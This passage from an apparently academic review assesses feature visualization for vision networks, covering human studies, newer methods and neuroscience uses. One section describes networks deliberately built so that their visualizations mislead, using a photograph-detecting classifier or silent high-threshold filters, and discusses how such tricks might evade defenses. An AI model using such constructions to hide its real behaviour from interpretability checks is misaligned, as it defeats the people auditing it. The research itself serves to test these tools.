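Olah and colleagues had argued that optimization separates what a channel responds to from things that merely appear alongside it. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, designed a task in which this advantage should matter. Participants saw two copies of a photograph, each with a 90-pixel square covering a different place, and had to pick the copy that activated the channel more. One square lowered the channel's activation as much as possible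 and the other as little as possible.

The experiment again used GoogLeNet and the method from *Feature Visualization*. It involved 323 crowd workers, and the analysis included 50 of them for each kind of reference image.

| Reference images | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| None | 60% |
| Optimized images | 67% (68% in the abstract) |
| Photographs, a mixture of both, or photographs blurred except for one important patch | 66% to 67% |

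Reference images helped participants a little, but optimized images helped no more than photographs. A participant could have scored 63% without any reference images by always choosing the copy with the main object uncovered. The two lead researchers also took the test and did only 1 to 6 points better than the crowd workers, so the workers' carelessness is unlikely to explain the results. A more serious limitation is that the square covering part of each copy is too crude to separate an eye from the face around it.

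### More networks and harder choices

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, used the first task again to test 767 units from nine networks. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 responses, of which 76,000 passed the quality checks. Photographs were more helpful than optimized images in every network. Larger networks and larger training sets didn't make units easier to understand.

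Optimized images from an adversarially trained ResNet-50 helped people significantly more than those from an ordinary ResNet-50. Adversarially trained networks rely less on fragile patterns, so this result supports the case for removing noise, although the experiment changed the network rather than the parameterization.

The scores for optimized images may also reflect how well the method suits each network, because researchers had tuned feature visualization mainly on GoogLeNet. Zimmermann and colleagues adjusted the number of optimization steps and how strongly the method favored varied images, to make the units' activations comparable. They kept the other settings unchanged, apparently including the Fourier parameterization.

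The easy version of the task compares the photographs that activate a unit most and least. For two networks, the researchers also used photographs with less extreme activations, starting at the 99th percentile. A photograph at that percentile still activates the unit more than 99% of the dataset does, yet accuracy with optimized images fell close to chance, and accuracy with photographs as references also fell sharply. So people learn little about a unit's more ordinary strong responses from images of its peak response.

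### Networks built to mislead

These studies used networks that nobody had tampered with, but Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, deliberately built networks whose visualizations are wrong. They call a visualization method unreliable if two units can have the same visualization but behave differently on relevant test images.

Their first construction makes a unit $A$ respond to feathers in photographs while its visualization shows a donut. It combines an existing feather unit $F$, a donut unit $D$ and a small classifier $E$, which outputs 1 for a photograph and 0 for a visualization in progress. With a large constant $k$, the wiring amounts to

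$$A = \max(0,\, D - kE) + \max(0,\, F - k(1 - E))$$

Suppose $D = 8$, $F = 2$ and $k = 100$. For a photograph, the first term is zero and $A = 2$, the feather value. For a visualization, the second term is zero and $A = 8$, the donut value. In that case the gradient passes only through the donut unit, so optimization produces an image of a donut.

The classifier's task is easy because the optimization starts from noise and its images never resemble photographs. The classifier was right 99.49% of the time. When Geirhos and colleagues replaced the visualizations of all of GoogLeNet's class units in this way, the network's accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

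Their second construction needs no classifier. Each unit gets an extra filter with a negative bias large enough to keep the filter's output at zero for every training photograph. For example, if the filter's highest value on a photograph is 10 and the bias is −12, the filter adds nothing, but a visualization that reaches 40 makes it add 28. The extra filter partly overlaps the original one, so maximizing the unit eventually activates the extra filter, which then dominates the image. In a ResNet-50 layer, all 512 units ended up with nearly the same visualization, and the network's accuracy did not change.

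A different parameterization might evade the classifier, which was trained to recognize one method's images and might misclassify a smoother or more natural image as a photograph. But an attacker who knew the new parameterization could retrain the classifier on it. The silent filters respond to unusually high activation, so they could produce misleading images with any parameterization that reaches it. Keeping activations within the range of photographs would probably be a better defense than changing $g$. These are inferences, since the attacks assume a fixed visualization method.

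Few people have a reason to build such a network, so the more important finding concerns ordinary ones. Geirhos and colleagues compared intermediate activations and found that visualizations and photographs took largely different paths through the network, even when they activated the same final unit. This weakens the claim that a visualization explains how the network processes photographs. The 82% accuracy shows that the images are still of some use, and Geirhos and colleagues still consider the method useful.

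They also prove that feature visualization is guaranteed to be reliable only for a very small set of functions, which excludes neural networks in general, because the location of a function's peak doesn't determine its values elsewhere. For example, $-(x - 3)^2$ and $-|x - 3|$ both peak at 3 but differ almost everywhere else. Changing the parameterization can lead the optimizer to another peak, but it can't reveal the function's values everywhere else.

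### Fixed magnitudes

MACO, the phase-only method of Fel and colleagues, is the strongest constraint that researchers have tested on people. It writes the image as

$$x = \mathcal{F}^{-1}\left(r e^{i\varphi}\right)$$

where $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ is the inverse Fourier transform. The magnitudes $r$ are averages over ImageNet photographs, and the optimizer changes only the phases $\varphi$. Phases can still produce shapes. Sine waves with 1, 3 and 5 cycles and strengths of 1, 1/3 and 1/5 add up to a rough step edge when they start together, but to an irregular ripple when they don't.

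Fel and colleagues introduced the constraint because the ordinary Fourier parameterization failed on newer networks. They averaged the spectra of visualizations for all 1,000 classes of a vision transformer and found much more high-frequency power than in photographs. They didn't see this excess in older networks such as VGG.

By Parseval's theorem, the sum of an image's squared pixel values is proportional to the sum of its squared Fourier magnitudes. Because MACO fixes those magnitudes, all its images have the same overall contrast before any final brightness adjustment. If a unit responds to one small object on a plain background, MACO can't produce that image. The remaining contrast appears as structure that may not contribute to the unit's response.

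MACO images scored better than Fourier images on similarity to photographs of the right class. Other classifiers also recognized them more often. For images made with a version of ResNet, six other classifiers recognized 82% to 97% of the MACO images and 20% to 64% of the Fourier images. However, the two methods used different random transformations, and an ablation on another vision transformer shows how much this matters. Both scores below measure distance from photographs using a network's activations, so lower is better.

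| Version | Distance of each image from its class (plausibility) | Distance between the two sets of images (FID) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MACO, complete | 571.7 | 211.0 |
| MACO without opacity map, crops or noise | 707.3 | 324.5 |
| Fourier with transformations | 673.3 | 259.0 |
| Fourier without transformations | 735.9 | 312.5 |

Without transformations, each method does best on one measure. Much of MACO's advantage in this test therefore comes from combining its fixed-magnitude constraint with crops and noise.

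The human study used the covered-photograph task with 174 participants, 19 classes and three networks. The odds of a correct answer were 1.9 times as high with plain MACO images as with Fourier images, and 1.5 times as high when the MACO images had an opacity map. Fourier images weren't significantly better than no images. These results are the best evidence here that a more constrained image can help people, although the different transformations may again explain part of the improvement.

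The study had no condition with photographs, so it can't show whether MACO closes the gap that Borowski and colleagues found. Also, all the units were class outputs, such as "peacock" and "broccoli". A participant who recognized a peacock could pick the photograph that showed more of it without learning which features the network uses.

### Starting from a photograph

*Feature Accentuation* (2024) keeps the ordinary Fourier parameterization but starts from a photograph $x_0$ instead of noise. It maximizes

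$$f(\tau(x)) - \lambda \, \lVert h(\tau(x)) - h(\tau(x_0)) \rVert$$

where $\tau$ is a random transformation and $h$ gives the activations of an early layer. The second term keeps the image close to the photograph as that layer represents it. If $\lambda$ is too small, new objects appear all over the image, and if it is too large, nothing visible changes. The paper also compares parameterizations by eye. Pixels gave noise, while the Fourier and MACO versions both gave meaningful changes. MACO was slightly noisier and had less contrast, perhaps because it was too constrained for this task.

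Unlike ordinary visualizations, these images pass the test. Across 1,751 photographs from 50 classes, the modified images' intermediate activations correlated more strongly with those of other photographs in the same class than the original photographs' activations did. Starting from a photograph makes a high correlation easier to reach but isn't enough on its own, because the correlation dropped when $\lambda$ was zero.

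A natural path through the network can still produce a misleading image. When the optimizer increased the "school bus" score of an iguana photograph, features of a school bus appeared, although the network had detected nothing like a bus in the original. The paper therefore recommends a mask that shows only the areas that already contributed to the response. To check whether the method itself produces the features, the paper also replaces trained weights with random ones, layer by layer. The intended bird features disappear, so they depend on what the network has learned.

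The human experiment covered 50 units in GoogLeNet's mixed4e layer. The photographs to be explained were chosen to activate a unit strongly but differ from its top example. Participants then chose which of two similar image crops activated the unit. Accuracy was 58.4% with modified photographs, 55.9% with the top example and 50.3% with neither. The paper reports 298 participants, though its three groups add up to 293.

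The difference between the first two is statistically significant in the paper's test ($p = 0.021$), but the printed standard errors are about 5 points, twice the difference. The test may have compared participants instead of units, in which case it provides little evidence that the advantage would hold for other units. The choice of photographs also favors the new method, since the researchers deliberately picked ones unlike the top example.

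### Matching the statistics of photographs

VITAL, by Görgün and colleagues, instead changes the objective to match the distribution of activations from about 50 photographs. It compares the distributions by sorting their values. Suppose a channel has activations of 2, 9 and 4 at three positions, and the sorted reference values are 1, 3 and 5. The smallest activation should become 1, the middle one 3 and the largest 5, so the targets are 1, 5 and 3. The mean squared error is $(1 + 16 + 1)/3 = 6$. Like a Gram matrix, this loss doesn't fix where a feature appears, but it discourages excessive repetition by penalizing channels that are active in more places than they are in the photographs.

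ResNet-50 assigned 99.9% of VITAL's class images to the right class, compared with 29.4% for MACO and 21.3% for Fourier images. A separate CLIP model recognized 66.6% of the VITAL images, 12.9% of the MACO images and 6.7% of the Fourier images, compared with 69.1% of real photographs. The MACO and Fourier results are surprisingly low for methods that directly maximize the class score. In tests by Fel and colleagues, even other networks recognized most MACO images. Differences in image size, network version and settings may have lowered the MACO and Fourier results here.

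A larger concern is that an image generated for a class can include features that are typical of photographs of that class but irrelevant to the network's decision. This can happen because the basic loss compares the image with those photographs and doesn't include the class unit. VITAL's relevance weighting reduces the problem. In one example, it removed the stem from an image of a mushroom and left mainly the cap. Görgün and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between an image that people understand easily and one that is faithful to the network's reasoning.

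In the first VITAL study, 58 people rated images and wrote labels for some of them. VITAL's images got higher ratings than MACO's, and the labels people wrote for them were closer to the true class. This shows that people can recognize the subject of the images, but not that they can predict the unit's behavior.

A second study with 42 people used the prediction task. For nine units inside ResNet-50, accuracy was 95.2% with VITAL (120 of 126 answers), 88.9% with MACO (112) and 87.3% with Fourier images (110). The study reports no control group without images, which matters because such groups can do well. In a pilot by Fel and colleagues, participants without visualizations scored 83% before the researchers moved the squares to make the task harder.

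### Which parameterizations people have tested

The tasks differ in difficulty, so the accuracies below are comparable only within a row.

| Study | Parameterization | Optimized images | Photographs | No images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Borowski and colleagues, first experiment | Fourier | 82% | 92% | Near 50% |
| Zimmermann and colleagues, covered photographs | Fourier | 67% | 66% to 67% | 60% |
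| Zimmermann and colleagues, nine networks | Apparently Fourier | Below photographs in every network | About 80% | Not tested |
| Fel and colleagues | Phases only | Better than Fourier | Not tested | Worse than MACO |
| *Feature Accentuation* | Fourier, starting from a photograph | 58.4% | 55.9% | 50.3% |
| Görgün and colleagues, units inside the network | Pixels, with a new objective | 95.2% | Not tested | Not reported |

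None of these studies tested images from a CPPN, an optimized alpha channel or a 3D object. MACO used opacity maps, but they had no effect on the optimization. The results for Fourier images therefore can't show whether these more unusual parameterizations help or mislead people.

The newer methods did better than Fourier images in their own tests, but they also use more information from photographs. To visualize a unit inside the network, VITAL uses the image patches that activate that unit most. The fairest comparison would show the VITAL image to one group of observers and those same patches to another. If the patches worked as well, the optimization would add little for this purpose.

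### Showing the image to a real neuron

Neuroscientists can also test an optimized image by showing it to the animal whose neuron it is supposed to excite. They can't backpropagate through a brain, so they usually record responses to many images, train a network to predict them, and optimize a new image to maximize the predicted response. If the neuron responds strongly to the new image, the prediction holds outside the network; otherwise, the optimizer may have exploited a quirk of the network.

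Geirhos and colleagues cite three 2019 studies that applied activation maximization in neuroscience. Walker and colleagues studied neurons in the primary visual cortex of mice, and Bashivan and colleagues studied neurons in V4, a later visual area, in macaques. Both groups optimized images using a network that predicts the neurons' responses, then showed the images to the animals. Ponce and colleagues used an image generator and evolved its input codes according to the responses of neurons in macaques. This method needs no predictive network or gradient, but it can find only images that the generator can produce. In any of these studies, a neuron may respond strongly to an image even if not everything in the image is necessary for the response.

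A single preferred image also can't show which changes leave a neuron's response the same. In *Learning Invariance Manifolds of Visual Sensory Neurons*, Baroni and colleagues addressed this with a coordinate network that takes a pixel's position and an extra input that stays the same across the image. Each value of the extra input gives a different image, and training favors images that all excite the neuron but differ from one another.

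A standard model of a complex cell, a type of neuron in the primary visual cortex, shows what the method should find. The cell responds to stripes with a certain orientation and width, wherever the light and dark bands fall. The model adds the squared outputs of two striped filters that are a quarter of a cycle apart. If the stripes have phase $\phi$ and the filters' outputs are $a\cos\phi$ and $a\sin\phi$, the response is

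$$a^2\cos^2\phi + a^2\sin^2\phi = a^2$$

This simulated neuron's response doesn't depend on $\phi$, so changing the extra input should slide the stripes sideways without changing the response. The researchers know a simulated neuron's invariances in advance, but not those of a channel in a classifier. The method recovered the known invariances.

Baroni and colleagues also applied it to a network fitted to recordings from the primary visual cortex, but they checked the generated images in the model, not in an animal. The images could therefore reflect the smoothness of the coordinate network or errors in the fitted model. Showing the whole series to the recorded neurons would test whether their responses stay constant.
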